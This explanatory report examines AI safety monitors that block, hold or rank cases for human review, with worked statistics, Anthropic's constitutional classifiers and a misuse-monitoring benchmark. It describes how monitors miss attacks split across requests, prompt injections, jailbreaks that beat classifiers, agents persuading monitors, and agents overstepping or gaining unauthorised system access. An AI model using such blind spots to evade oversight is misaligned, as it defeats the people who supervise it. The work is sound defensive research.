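# Safety monitors that rank cases for human review instead of issuing verdicts

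## Scores, thresholds and review queues

A safety monitor is a program, often a language model, that reads what people ask of an AI system, or what the system does, and scores how likely each case is to be harmful. Companies run monitors because a popular service handles far more conversations in a day than any staff could read. A score above a fixed threshold can trigger an automatic action, such as blocking a reply. Alternatively, the scores can rank cases for people to review in order until their time runs out. The same monitor can serve both designs, and many organisations combine them, but the two differ in cost, speed and how they fail. Content moderators, computer security teams, tax offices and emergency departments face a similar choice.

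### What a monitor reads and what it produces

Monitors look for misuse by users and misbehaviour by AI agents. In misuse, a user wants help with something harmful, such as fraud or malware. An agent is a language model that works in a loop and acts through tools such as a web browser or a command line. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, which describes the safeguards on the AI company's coding agent, lists four reasons why an agent might take a dangerous action. The agent may take more initiative than the user would approve, misjudge how much a command will affect, follow hostile instructions planted in a file or web page (prompt injection), or pursue a goal of its own.

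*Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) describes any monitor by three components: the part of the record it reads, the points at which it gives a score, and the function that turns what it reads into that score. The first component affects how well a monitor catches attacks split across several requests. In one of the paper's examples, a user asks an agent to find a company's staff portal, draft an email to employees in the style of the IT department, open an email account, send the message, save the replies to a file and log in to the portal. Most of these requests would pass on their own, but together they amount to password theft. On attacks split up in this way, a monitor that read only the agent's current message still caught 78% of the harmful conversations while flagging at most 10% of the harmless ones, and a monitor that reread the whole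 conversation at every step caught 96%. Rereading takes more computation, because the text to process grows roughly with the square of the conversation's length.

Some harms are not visible even in a whole conversation. A request to click a button on a website could be part of a software test or of a click farm, which defrauds advertisers, and only the pattern across many requests shows which. *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization*, by Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues, describes a way to find such patterns. A language model condenses each interaction to a few hundred tokens (word fragments), then summarises a user's summaries together. The model also assigns a harm tier, which Anthropic's staff use to choose what to read.

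But more text can also make a monitor worse. The monitor on Anthropic's coding agent sees only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls (the commands it issues). Anthropic removes the agent's explanations so that the agent cannot persuade the monitor to approve a bad command. When Anthropic restored the explanations and added the tools' output, the monitor became worse at catching overeager actions.

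A suspicion score is the number a monitor gives a case, where higher means more suspicious. Pramod and colleagues ask most of their monitors for a few sentences of reasoning and a score from 1 to 10, and they average five attempts for the models they run themselves. Other monitors produce a probability, a tier or a plain yes or no. A yes or no is enough to trigger a block, but it can't rank the flagged cases.

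### Verdict, ranking and hold

In a **verdict design**, a score above a fixed threshold triggers an action without a person deciding. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, works this way in its "auto mode". The monitor checks each risky command before it runs, and when it blocks one, the agent receives the reason and usually tries another approach. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), new sessions for individual and team subscribers have started in this mode since August 2026. Chat services also have milder options than blocking. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes monitors that can add instructions to steer a reply or, in a narrow set of cases, stop it. Warnings and account bans come after an investigation of the user's pattern of behaviour.

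In a **ranking design**, scores only set the order in which people review cases. The **audit budget** is the number or share of cases that people can review in a given time, and the **cut-off** is the score of the last case they review within that budget. Unlike a threshold, which a designer sets in advance, the cut-off moves with traffic. It rises on a day with many suspicious conversations and falls on a quiet one, while the workload stays the same. A fixed threshold would instead send reviewers more cases on the busy day.

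A **hold** pauses an action until a person has reviewed it. Claude Code's older default was to ask for approval before running a command or changing a file, which put a hold on nearly everything. In auto mode, the agent stops for a hold and asks the user after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session. Like a block, a hold can prevent harm, and it leaves the decision to a person, but somebody has to wait for the answer.

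Ranked review usually happens after the fact. GovAI's *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents* describes how AI companies monitor the agents that do their internal work. Once an agent's actions are complete, a monitor reads the transcripts (records of what the agent did) and flags the suspicious ones. Human reviewers then examine the flagged activity and decide how to respond. According to *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026), Anthropic's monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts a week, or one to two in every thousand, and people review about 50 of them. AI agents often review the flagged transcripts before people do. Since people read only about one flagged transcript in 2,000, whether they see a particular one depends almost entirely on how the company picks the 50.

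Reviewers learn the truth only about cases chosen for review, a problem that statisticians call **selective labels**. If a monitor gives low scores to some type of harm, that harm never reaches the top of the list, and it will seem from the review records not to exist. The usual remedy is a **random audit**, in which people also review some cases drawn by chance, with known probabilities, to learn what the ranking misses.

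### An invented service

To define the remaining terms, suppose a service handles 1,000,000 conversations a day, of which 200 are harmful, and its reviewers can read 1,000. Suspicion scores follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) within each group, with an average of 0 for harmless conversations and 3 for harmful ones. Both groups have a standard deviation of 1, so about two thirds of each group's scores lie within one point of its average. Real scores don't fit a bell curve this neatly, but the same arithmetic applies.

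The **base rate** is the share of all cases that are harmful: 200 in 1,000,000, which is 0.02%, or one in 5,000.

A common measure of a monitor's quality is its **AUC** ("area under the curve"), the chance that a randomly chosen harmful case scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. Here the harmful case's score minus the harmless one's is normally distributed with mean 3 and standard deviation √2, so the AUC is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below 3/√2 ≈ 2.12, which is about 0.98. A monitor with that AUC is very good, comparable to the best that Pramod and colleagues tested.

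Now the reviewers take the 1,000 highest scores. The cut-off c is the level at which the two groups together fill the audit budget:

999,800 × P(Z > c) + 200 × P(Z > c − 3) = 1,000

where Z is a standard normal variable. The solution is c ≈ 3.12. Above it lie about 91 harmful conversations and 909 harmless ones, which gives three more measures:

- **Recall**, the share of harmful cases that the monitor flags or people review, is 91 out of 200, or 45%.
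- **Precision**, the share of flagged or reviewed cases that are harmful, is 91 out of 1,000, or 9.1%.
- The **false-positive rate**, the share of harmless cases that the monitor flags, is 909 out of 999,800, or 0.09%.

### Why a good monitor yields a mostly harmless list

Reviewers find that 91% of the conversations they read are harmless, even with a false-positive rate below one in a thousand, because harmful conversations are rare. A harmful conversation is about 500 times as likely as a harmless one to score above the cut-off (45% against 0.09%), but harmless conversations outnumber harmful ones by about 5,000 to 1, so the list contains ten harmless cases for every harmful one. In general, the odds of harm within the list equal the odds of harm in all traffic, multiplied by recall and divided by the false-positive rate.

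On a laboratory test set in which half the conversations are harmful, the same monitor with the same cut-off of 3.12 would have the same recall and false-positive rate, but its precision would be 99.8%. Pramod and colleagues avoid summary measures that depend on precision because whoever builds a benchmark sets the share of harmful cases, which is usually far higher than in real traffic. A vendor's precision figure therefore means little unless the reader also knows the share of harmful cases in the data used to measure it.

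Some of the 91% is also unavoidable. There are only 200 harmful conversations and 1,000 places on the list, so even a perfect monitor would leave the reviewers with 800 harmless ones. The list is still much better than no monitor. Reviewers find 91 harmful conversations a day from the ranked list, but would find about one every five days if they picked 1,000 conversations at random each day.

Moving the score level up or down trades recall against precision:

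| Score level | Harmful cases above it | Harmless cases above it | Recall | False-positive rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.72 | 180 | about 42,700 | 90% | 4.3% | 0.4% |
| 3.12 | 91 | 909 | 45% | 0.09% | 9.1% |
| 4 | 32 | 32 | 16% | 0.003% | 50% |
| 5 | about 5 | 0.3 | 2% | 0.00003% | 94% |

Suppose the service blocks automatically, and its managers want at least nine in ten blocks to be correct. They need a threshold near 5, and they will stop about five harmful conversations out of 200. To catch 90% of the harm, they must block nearly 43,000 harmless conversations a day, and each of those users loses a reply. If the service ranks cases for review instead, a harmless case near the top takes up a few minutes of a reviewer's time, and the user may never know.

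Claude Code's auto mode shows the same trade-off in practice. A fast first stage, told to err on the side of blocking, flagged 8.5% of ordinary actions and missed 6.6% of dangerous ones. Anthropic then added a slower second stage that reasons about whatever the first stage flags. This cut false positives to 0.4% but raised misses to 17%. The miss rates are rough because they come from only 52 real overeager actions.

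Real harm can be far rarer than one case in 5,000. In 2026 Anthropic searched roughly 481 million transcripts, mostly of tests and training runs, for cases of its models gaining unauthorised access to real computer systems. A first scan looked for signs of internet access and flagged 9.2 million transcripts. Claude, the company's own model, read these because human reviewers would have needed 25 years at a total of 1,000 a day. The search identified four incidents, all of which the company already knew about.

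### Where ranked review comes from

Tax offices ranked cases for review long before AI companies existed. The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) scores tax returns with a formula called the Discriminant Function (DIF), and examiners audit returns that score high. *How the Internal Revenue Service Selects and Audits Individual Income Tax Returns*, a report by Congress's auditors at the GAO, explains that the IRS developed the scale from random samples of returns. By 1979 the National Bureau of Standards was measuring how well the ranking of returns by DIF score matched their ranking by the tax changes that audits produced.

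Even after forty years of use, there is still dispute over whether the IRS's scoring formula ranks the right tax returns highest. *Improvements in Return Scoring and Resource Allocation at the Strategic Level* (2019), a report by the US Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA), found that in most classes of return, the highest-scoring returns that revenue agents examined did not necessarily bring in more tax than lower-scoring ones. The IRS disagreed and said that data from its random audits supported the formula.

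Security teams receive more alerts than their analysts can open, so they have long sorted them by severity. Social media platforms adopted ranking later. Facebook's reviewers originally worked through posts that users had reported, and its parent company, Meta, concedes that they often spent too much time on reports of posts that were minor violations or plainly broke no rule. *How We Review Content*, by Meta directors King and Gotimer, described a system introduced around 2020 that put the most critical posts first instead of taking reports chronologically, judging them by factors such as severity, virality and likelihood of violation. From the start, the software could also remove posts it rated as almost certain violations, and it ranked the less certain cases for people to review. Tech Brew's *Facebook Shifts Moderation Queue to Machine Learning Systems* put the number of moderators at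 roughly 15,000.

AI safety research that treats the agent itself as a possible adversary also assumes that human review is limited. Pramod and colleagues note that this research typically assumes people can review only a small fixed share of what the agent does, such as 2%.

### The questions a designer must answer

Anyone who builds or judges such a monitor has to settle several questions, and the later answers depend on the earlier ones:

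1. Should a given score block a case, hold it, or only place it in a queue?
2. Do the scores order cases well enough, especially at the very top, to support a ranking?
3. Which cases should come first when the likeliest harm is not the gravest or the most urgent?
4. How many reviewers does the queue need, and what happens to the cases they never reach?
5. What should a reviewer see, and what may follow from the reviewer's decision?
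6. How many cases should go to random audit, and how should the organisation draw them?
7. What will users or agents change once they know that a monitor ranks them?
8. Who bears the false alarms, and when does the law treat a score as a decision in its own right?

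## Deciding whether a score should block, hold or queue a case

### When a block is worth its cost

Suppose a conversation has a probability p of being harmful. Letting a harmful conversation through causes a loss L, and blocking a harmless one has a cost C. If the service lets the conversation continue, its expected loss is p × L. If it blocks, its expected loss is (1 − p) × C, since a block only does damage when the conversation was harmless. Blocking is the cheaper choice when

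p × L > (1 − p) × C, which is the same as p > C / (L + C).

If missing a harmful conversation is 99 times as bad as blocking a harmless one, the service should block anything with more than a 1% chance of harm, even though most of what it blocks near that threshold will be harmless. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, derives the general form of this rule and applies it to card payments. In Elkan's example, a bank loses the full amount of a fraudulent payment it approves and earns 2% of a genuine one. Refusing a genuine payment costs the bank $20 because it annoys the customer, and refusing a fraudulent one is worth $20 because it may prevent further fraud. The bank should therefore refuse a $100 payment if the chance of fraud is above about 15%, and a $10,000 payment if it is above about 2%.

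For the invented service, the rule translates into a score. A harmful conversation is e^(3s − 4.5) times as likely as a harmless one to have the score s, and harmless conversations outnumber harmful ones by 4,999 to 1. The odds of harm at that score are therefore e^(3s − 4.5) / 4,999. Setting these odds equal to C/L gives the blocking threshold:

s = 4.34 + ln(C/L) / 3

| Loss L from a missed harm | Block when p exceeds | Threshold | Harmful conversations blocked per day | Harmless conversations blocked per day |
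|---|---|---|---|---|
| C/4 | 80% | 4.80 | 7 | 0.8 |
| C | 50% | 4.34 | 18 | 7 |
| 10C | 9% | 3.57 | 57 | about 180 |
| 39C | 2.5% | 3.12 | 91 | 909 |
| 100C | 1% | 2.80 | 116 | about 2,500 |
| 1,000C | 0.1% | 2.04 | 166 | about 21,000 |

Managers who instead ask for nine in ten blocks to be correct need a threshold of about 4.8, the top row of the table. That threshold is right only if blocking a harmless user is four times as bad as letting a harmful conversation through, and few managers would think so if the harm were malware. The mistake is easy to make because precision is an average over all the cases the service blocks, while the rule concerns the least suspicious of them. At 4.8, precision is 90% and the least suspicious blocked case has an 80% chance of harm. At 3.12, the figures are 9.1% and 2.5%.

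### What counts towards L and C

L includes only the harm that a block prevents, which is little if an attacker can get the same help elsewhere. Anthropic applies this reasoning to Claude Fable 5, a model it released in June 2026. It aims to stop the model from finding software vulnerabilities that other widely available models can't find. It treats searching for easier ones as low-risk, since defenders need to do it too, but still blocks a large fraction of these requests as a precaution.

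C depends on what the user or agent gets instead of the blocked action. When the monitor on Claude Code wrongly blocks a command, Anthropic counts the loss as a single retry. When a monitor flags a request to Fable 5, a less capable model answers it. Both arrangements make C smaller, which justifies blocking at a lower probability of harm.

Fable 5 also shows the effect of a very large L. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the company launched the model with almost all biology questions blocked because misuse in that field could be catastrophic. The alternative was to delay the release by weeks or months. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) calls the band of probably harmless requests that Anthropic's monitors block on purpose a "safety margin". When researchers at Amazon found a way around the cybersecurity safeguards, Anthropic trained a new monitor that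 blocks the technique in over 99% of cases but also flags harmless coding requests more often.

The safeguards activated in less than 5% of sessions on average, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 is out for public use*. But some users lost more than that average suggests. In independent tests described in *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, the model's score on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science questions, fell from 93% to 56%. In August 2026 Anthropic retrained the biology monitor with more detailed rules about harmless uses, which cut the number of diverted biology requests by about 85%. Anthropic's view of L had not changed, but the new monitor was better at distinguishing harmless questions from dangerous ones, so fewer harmless questions scored above the line. Professional work in virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to the weaker model.

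### Scores that are not probabilities

The blocking rule needs a true probability, and a monitor's output often isn't one, even when it looks like a percentage. If a developer trains a monitor on data in which half the conversations are harmful, it might give a new conversation a 99% chance of harm, or odds of 99 to 1. But in the invented service only 1 conversation in 5,000 is harmful, so the starting odds are 1 to 4,999 instead of 1 to 1. The correct odds for the new conversation are therefore 99 to 4,999, a probability of about 2%. Elkan proves a general formula for this correction, assuming that harmful and harmless conversations each look the same in training as in real traffic and only their proportions differ.

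The correction multiplies every case's odds by the same number, so it changes the probabilities but not the order of the cases. Similarly, Elkan notes that naive Bayesian classifiers, a simple kind of statistical model, tend to give probabilities that are too close to 0 or 1 but still rank cases correctly. A ranking design can use such a monitor unchanged, while a verdict design needs someone to find the right threshold by testing on real traffic, and to find it again when the traffic changes.

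### Same cases, different consequences

Ranking doesn't make a monitor any better at telling harmful from harmless. Take the k highest-scoring cases on a given day and call the lowest score among them t. Reviewing the top k is then the same as reviewing everything that scores t or more. It works the other way round as well, since any threshold selects the top k for some k. In the invented service, the top 1,000 conversations are exactly those above 3.12. (Ties are the exception. If a monitor scores from 1 to 10, thousands of conversations can share the score at the cut-off, and someone has to decide which of them to read.)

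The difference is who decides. Reviewers who judge correctly won't block the 909 harmless users, but a stranger will have read what those users wrote. Reviewers can also check information that wasn't in the monitor's input, such as an account's history.

A block takes effect before the user receives the reply or the agent's command runs, whereas reviewers usually see the case afterwards. Even a fast monitor can be too slow to prevent the first harm. For example, IT Brief Australia reports that OpenAI's monitor for its internal coding agents reviews interactions within 30 minutes of their end.

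Changes in traffic affect automatic blocking and a review queue differently. If traffic doubled with the same mix, a threshold of 3.12 would select 2,000 conversations a day, and software could block them all without extra staff. Reviewers who can read only 1,000 would stop at a score of about 3.33, and their recall would fall from 45% to 37%. A drop in the rate of harm is a bigger problem for a fixed threshold. If only 20 conversations a day were harmful instead of 200, just under half of the blocks at a threshold of 4.8 would be correct, down from 90%, and nobody would notice unless someone checked the blocks. The queue would also contain fewer harmful cases, but the reviewers would notice this as they read.

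### How much harm each design prevents

A fair comparison of the designs has to count the harm they prevent, since finding a harmful conversation is only useful if someone can still act on it. Suppose that reviewers recognise every harmful conversation they read and can still prevent 30% of the harm at that point, for example by closing a fraudster's account before most of the victims have paid.

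| Design | Harmful conversations reached | Harm prevented, in conversations' worth | Harmless users blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block above 4.8 | 7 | 7 | fewer than 1 |
| Queue the top 1,000 | 91 | 27 | 0 |
| Block above 3.12 | 91 | 91 | 909 |

The queue prevents almost four times as much harm as the cautious block. The block would prevent more only if reviewers could prevent less than about 8% of the harm in each case. That would usually be true if the user had already copied a set of harmful instructions, or if a database had been deleted without a backup.

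Blocking everything above 3.12 prevents 64 conversations' worth more harm than the queue does, but it also makes 909 wrong blocks, or about 14 for each extra harmful conversation. If a missed harm is more than 14 times as bad as a wrong block, blocking is better than the queue even before counting the reviewers' wages. That condition seems easy to meet for help with malware, but it is much harder to meet if the "block" closes an account or interrupts a company's urgent work.

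### The strongest case for verdicts

The best evidence for letting a score decide comes from Anthropic's constitutional classifiers, monitors that stop its Claude models from helping people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. L is enormous here, and reviewing a case later can't take back what a user has read. The monitors have to withstand jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's safeguards), especially universal jailbreaks, which work on most questions in a field.

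*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) starts from a "constitution", a plain-language list of what the model may and may not help with. The model may explain the properties of household chemicals, for example, but may not help purify restricted ones. A language model uses this list to write training examples for two monitors. One reads the user's prompt, and the other reads the reply as it is generated, estimating after every token how likely the full reply is to be harmful. If the estimate passes a threshold, the system stops the reply.

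The prototype refused about 44% of traffic on Claude's website, far too much for a real product, but it was hard to break. Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, and about 183 people spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more looking for one. None of the jailbreaks they reported got the prototype to answer all ten test questions in even half the detail an unrestricted model would give.

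For a later version, aimed at chemical weapons, Sharma and colleagues set the thresholds without estimating L or C. They limited false positives to between 0.5% and 5% in several sets of test conversations, then chose the thresholds that caught the most jailbreaks within those limits. The model blocked 95% of attempted jailbreaks with the monitors, compared with 14% without them. The monitors also raised refusals on real traffic by 0.38 percentage points and computation by 23.7%. The refusal figure is based on about 19 extra refusals in a sample of 5,000 conversations.

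In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) reduced both refusals and computation by splitting the work into two stages. A probe, a simple formula applied to numbers that Claude computes anyway while it writes, checks every exchange. It passes about 5.5% of traffic to a small language model that reads the prompt and the reply together, and a weighted average of the two scores determines whether the system refuses. The probe can raise many false alarms because each one uses only a little computing time and doesn't by itself block a reply. In a month-long trial on real traffic, the system refused 0.05% of the time, which would be 500 conversations a day in the invented service. Anthropic puts the extra computation at roughly 1%.

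The successor also did well against people trying to break it. In about 198,000 attempts over 1,736 hours, testers found no universal jailbreak and one serious weakness, meaning an attack that got detailed answers to more than five of the eight test questions. Testers of an older system had found 13 such weaknesses in 695,000 attempts. At that rate, testers would have found three or four in 198,000 attempts, so some of the improvement could be luck. Cunningham and colleagues also report that experts outside the bounty programme, using automated tools and a lot of effort, found universal jailbreaks for an intermediate two-stage version without the probe.

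These monitors separate harmful from harmless conversations much better than the invented one. Catching 95% of attacks while refusing 0.38% of ordinary traffic corresponds to a gap of about 4.3 between the two groups' average scores, compared with 3 for the invented service. At that larger gap, blocking with 90% precision would stop about 106 of the 200 harmful conversations instead of 7. A moderate improvement in a monitor can therefore make blocking the main defence instead of a marginal measure.

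Weapons are an unusually easy subject for a monitor, because the forbidden content is fairly narrow and often recognisable from the text. When a click farm asks a model to press a button, the text doesn't show that the request is harmful. Monitors for that kind of harm will probably not separate harmful cases from harmless ones as well, however much training data they have.

### When a hold is better

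A hold avoids both kinds of mistake if the reviewer is reliable, but it delays the case and takes the reviewer's time. If H is the loss from that delay and time, and the reviewer is perfect, a hold is better than letting the case through when p × L > H, and better than blocking it when (1 − p) × C > H. If a missed harm is 100 times as bad as a wrong block, and a hold is a tenth as bad as a wrong block, the service should hold every case with a probability of harm between 0.1% and 90%.

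This range depends heavily on how many harmful cases the reviewer catches. If the reviewer misses one in ten, blocking outright becomes better than holding at about 8% instead of 90%, because the missed cases do so much harm. If the reviewer catches only 13.6%, there is hardly any reason to have holds, since they are the best choice only between about 0.7% and 1%.

Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers for a coding study and replaced one of the approval requests in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time, while the monitor in Claude Code blocked 89% of the same commands. Of the 116 commands that the monitor let through, the testers caught six. Their refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests.

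The testers weren't working on their own projects and had little at stake, and Anthropic makes the monitor that did best in the comparison. Still, real users of Claude Code approve 97% of such requests. Most of those requests are surely harmless, but the same users reject 39% of the plans the agent proposes, so they can be critical when the question is worth their attention. This suggests reserving holds for rare and important actions. Anthropic still recommends that people check high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

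Someone also has to decide what happens while a case waits for review. A command in Claude Code doesn't run while it waits, but Meta leaves some posts up on Facebook and Instagram. Meta's *Reviewing high-impact content accurately via our cross-check system* describes extra human review of posts that the company's software or reviewers have already judged to break the rules. These posts stay up until the extra review is finished. Meta ranks them by the risk of a wrongful removal, considering how likely a mistake is, how many people the post will reach and how severe the penalty would be. This protects journalists who post from war zones, for example, but posts that do break the rules stay visible for longer. In 2021 Meta reviewed several thousand cases a day this way, a small share of the millions of items it acted on.

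### Choosing a design and combining them

Blocking is better when the harm is instant or irreversible and a wrong block would do little harm. A command that would send a company's passwords to a stranger meets both conditions, because no later review can undo it and the agent can try something else. A hold is better if a wrong block would also do serious harm, provided that such cases are rare and a competent reviewer can answer quickly. A queue is usually enough for harm that builds up over days or that a reviewer can partly undo.

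Repeat offenders strengthen the case for a queue. Suppose reviewers ban every harmful user they find, and that each of those users would otherwise have had one more harmful conversation. Each find then prevents 1.3 conversations' worth of harm instead of 0.3, and the queue prevents 118 a day, compared with 91 for blocking at the same threshold. The monitor also has several chances to catch a repeat offender. With a recall of 45%, a user who has five harmful conversations has a 95% chance of appearing in the queue at least once, although the chance is lower if the monitor keeps making the same mistake about that user. A service could also ban people automatically, but a wrongful ban is far worse than a lost reply, so automatic bans would require a much higher probability of harm.

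Most services can do better with a mixed design, which blocks the near-certain cases, sends the uncertain ones to reviewers and leaves the rest alone. If the invented service blocks conversations that score above 4.8 and its reviewers read the next 1,000, it prevents 32 conversations' worth of harm a day, compared with 27 for the queue alone, and blocks fewer than one harmless user. Lowering the threshold to 4 prevents about 50 but blocks 32 harmless users. Blocking also spares reviewers some of the most obvious cases, which leaves time for harder ones. King and Gotimer gave this as a reason for Meta's move towards automatic removal, which the company had already used for spam for years.

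The earlier rule also sets the boundary between blocking and review, but review would recover 30% of the harm anyway, so a block saves only the other 70%. The service should therefore block when p exceeds C / (0.7L + C). If L is 10C, that raises the threshold from 9% to 12.5%. Faster reviewers would recover more of the harm, so the service could leave more cases to them. The lower boundary is the review cut-off, which depends on how many cases people can read. About 999,000 conversations a day fall below it and are never reviewed, and more than 100 of them are harmful.

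## Testing whether the scores can support a ranking

Reviewers in the invented service read only the top 0.1% of conversations. To find out whether a monitor is good enough for this, a designer has to measure how many harmful conversations it ranks in that top 0.1%. Most figures that developers publish don't measure this.

### Measuring the top of the list

Accuracy, the share of cases a monitor classifies correctly, is misleading when harm is rare. If the hypothetical monitor flags the 1,000 highest-scoring conversations each day, it flags 909 harmless ones and misses 109 harmful ones. That is 1,018 mistakes, for an accuracy of 99.90%. A monitor that never flags anything has a higher accuracy, 99.98%, because its only mistakes are the 200 harmful conversations it misses.

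F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, depends on the share of harmful cases in the test, just as precision does. At the cut-off of 3.12, the invented monitor has an F1 of 0.15 on real traffic and 0.63 on a test set in which half the conversations are harmful. A team that chose the threshold with the best F1 on that test set would set it at about 1.45, which would flag about 73,500 harmless conversations a day on real traffic.

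AUC doesn't depend on the base rate, but it averages recall over all false-positive rates from 0 to 100%. The reviewers' list uses only rates up to about 0.09%. The three monitors below all have an AUC of 0.983 and differ only in the average and spread of the scores they give to harmful conversations.

| Average harmful score | Standard deviation | Harmful conversations in the top 1,000 | Recall in the top 1,000 | Recall in the top 10% of traffic |
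|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.37 | 0.5 | 15 | 7% | 99% |
| 3 | 1 | 91 | 45% | 96% |
| 3.82 | 1.5 | 135 | 68% | 95% |

The third monitor gives some harmful conversations very low scores, but it scores many others higher than almost any harmless conversation. That makes it the best of the three for a short list and the worst for a long one. The relevant figure is therefore recall at the audit budget reviewers will have. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) cites earlier work that found the same problem in real monitors. On four sets of agent tasks, monitors that ranked cases well still failed to give usable first alerts at low false-alarm rates.

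Measuring recall at a small budget takes many harmless test cases. With 525, a monitor with a false-positive rate of 0.09% would raise half a false alarm on average. Even if it raised none, its true false-positive rate could be as high as about 0.6%, or 5,700 false alarms a day. A test that should produce ten false alarms needs about 11,000 harmless conversations. These are easy to collect, because a random sample of ordinary traffic is almost entirely harmless and people need to check only the few conversations that score highest. Harmful examples are harder to get. Testers usually write them or take them from past cases, so recall on a test set may differ from recall on live traffic. A service can estimate recall on live traffic only with random audits.

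### One monitor, two threats

The benchmark by Pramod and colleagues compares 17 monitor configurations on about 6,200 transcripts of AI agents. Some contain decomposition attacks, which are split across several requests, like the password theft described earlier. Others contain prompt injections, and harmless transcripts serve as a comparison for both. The attacks come from earlier datasets, but a single language model, Google's Gemma 4, wrote the agents' replies and made up the tool outputs.

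The monitor that rereads the whole conversation had the highest recall on decomposition attacks, 96%, under the benchmark's 10% limit on false positives. About 95% of its flags on the test set were correct, but in the invented service the same recall and false positive rate would produce about 100,000 false alarms a day and a precision of 0.2%. Recall wouldn't stay at 96% on a short list either. In the table above, the invented monitor's recall falls from 96% to 45%.

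This monitor rates how malicious the tasks are overall. Its AUC was 0.96 on decomposition attacks and 0.52 on prompt injections, which is hardly better than chance. In the harmless injection transcripts, the agent encounters a planted instruction and ignores it. The monitor gave the instruction a high score whether or not the agent obeyed it.

Pramod and colleagues then asked the same model to read the same text but rate the agent's current action. The AUC on injections rose to 0.985, while on decomposition attacks it fell only from 0.960 to 0.952. Ready-made safety models also did worse on injections, with Llama Guard 4 falling from 0.91 to 0.80 and Qwen3Guard from 0.90 to 0.63. These models' lists of harmful content have no category for an agent that follows an outsider's instructions.

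In a review queue, the first version of the monitor would put failed attacks alongside successful ones. The most capable agents in the source data mostly refused the planted instructions, so reviewers might spend much of their day reading about failed attacks. A good result on one threat therefore doesn't justify trusting the ranking on another, and a designer should measure recall separately for each threat the queue has to cover.

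### Flags that come early

A monitor that holds or blocks actions also has to flag a case at the right time. Pramod and colleagues define a harm window that opens when the agent first commits to a harmful action and closes when it carries out the attacker's overall goal. In a 72-message version of the password-theft attack, the agent drafts the fake IT email at message 14. The window opens at message 25, when the agent starts to send it, and closes at message 68, when the agent emails stolen financial data to the attacker.

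Most monitors caught 78% to 96% of the decomposition attacks, but their first flag fell inside the harm window in only 14% to 50% of them. The lowest figure among all ten monitors that met the false-positive limit was 6%. Nearly all of the badly timed flags came too early. Pramod and colleagues examined 21 of these early flags. Eighteen were on preparation, such as drafting the phishing email or searching for someone's login details. Two were on steps that were already harmful, so the label was late, and one had no basis.

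Early flags do little harm in a queue that people read after the fact, because the reviewer has the finished transcript and can see what the preparation led to. If an early flag instead holds the case until someone reviews it, the reviewer would see only a draft email about a security update and might well approve it. An early block would prevent the attack, but it would also stop people who draft such emails for staff training.

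The monitor that works best for a review queue may therefore be the wrong choice for deciding when to place a hold. The monitor with the highest recall (96%) had a well-timed first flag in only 17% of attacks. A two-step monitor, in which one model call picks out suspicious quotations and another scores them, caught 93% of attacks and had a well-timed first flag in 50%. Part of this gap is an artefact, because the first monitor often flagged the user's request one message before the agent acted on it. Moving those flags to the agent's next message raises the 17% to 41%.

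Even these timing figures are optimistic, because Pramod and colleagues chose each threshold on the same harmless transcripts they used to measure false positives. They also set the thresholds on a separate tenth of those transcripts, and repeated this with 500 random splits. On decomposition attacks, the share of well-timed flags fell by about 12 percentage points on average, while average recall hardly changed.

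Some individual thresholds were very inaccurate, though. The separate tenth contained only 58 transcripts, so about six of them determined the 10% threshold. When Alibaba's Qwen3.6 ran the two-step monitor, the threshold flagged 1.3% of harmless transcripts instead of 10%, and recall was 54% instead of 86%. A queue avoids this kind of error because its cut-off depends on how many cases the reviewers have time to read.

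### Requests that the model refused

Pramod and colleagues also made 1,644 transcripts that copy a harmful one until the agent refuses to continue. If it refuses at the first harmful step, it has done nothing harmful. Monitors that judge the agent's actions still flagged 28% to 48% of these transcripts on most models, even with thresholds that flag at most 10% of ordinary harmless ones. The monitor that judges the overall goal flagged 82% to 99% on nearly every model. It usually scored the refusal message at least 8 out of 10, apparently because a refusal that mentions fraud looks like evidence of fraud.

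Whether these refused requests are false alarms depends on what the reviewers are meant to find. A service that bans people for repeated attempts at fraud may want to know about failed attempts. But failed attempts take up places that could go to successful attacks. If the invented service's model refused 2,000 harmful requests a day and 30% of them scored above the cut-off, they would fill 600 of the 1,000 places. A separate list for refused requests, with its own smaller audit budget, would prevent this.

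Part of the problem is how a monitor's scores are combined. In 561 of 582 matched pairs, a monitor that judges actions gave a higher score to the agent's harmful step than to its refusal at the same point, so it could tell the two apart. But the benchmark scores a transcript by its most suspicious message, and a later refusal can't lower that maximum. A service that reviews finished transcripts could have the monitor give each whole transcript a single score, but it would need to test whether brief harmful actions in long transcripts score too low.

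### Ties and the saturation floor

Suppose the invented monitor gives the same top score to 0.5% of traffic, so that 5,000 conversations tie for 1,000 review places. About 132 of them are harmful, but the scores don't show reviewers which ones to choose. If reviewers pick 1,000 at random, they find about 26 harmful conversations instead of the 91 they would find with exact scores, and recall drops from 45% to 13%. The monitor's AUC falls by less than 0.002, so a designer who looks only at AUC would miss the problem.

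Pramod and colleagues call the blocking version of this problem a **saturation floor**. If a monitor gives its maximum score to a share φ of harmless cases, any threshold that flags anything has a false-positive rate of at least φ. The monitor that judges the overall goal gave the maximum score to 63% of the harmless injection transcripts, so its false-positive rate could not be set between zero and 63%. Some monitors with worked examples in their instructions had floors of 10% to 31% on decomposition attacks.

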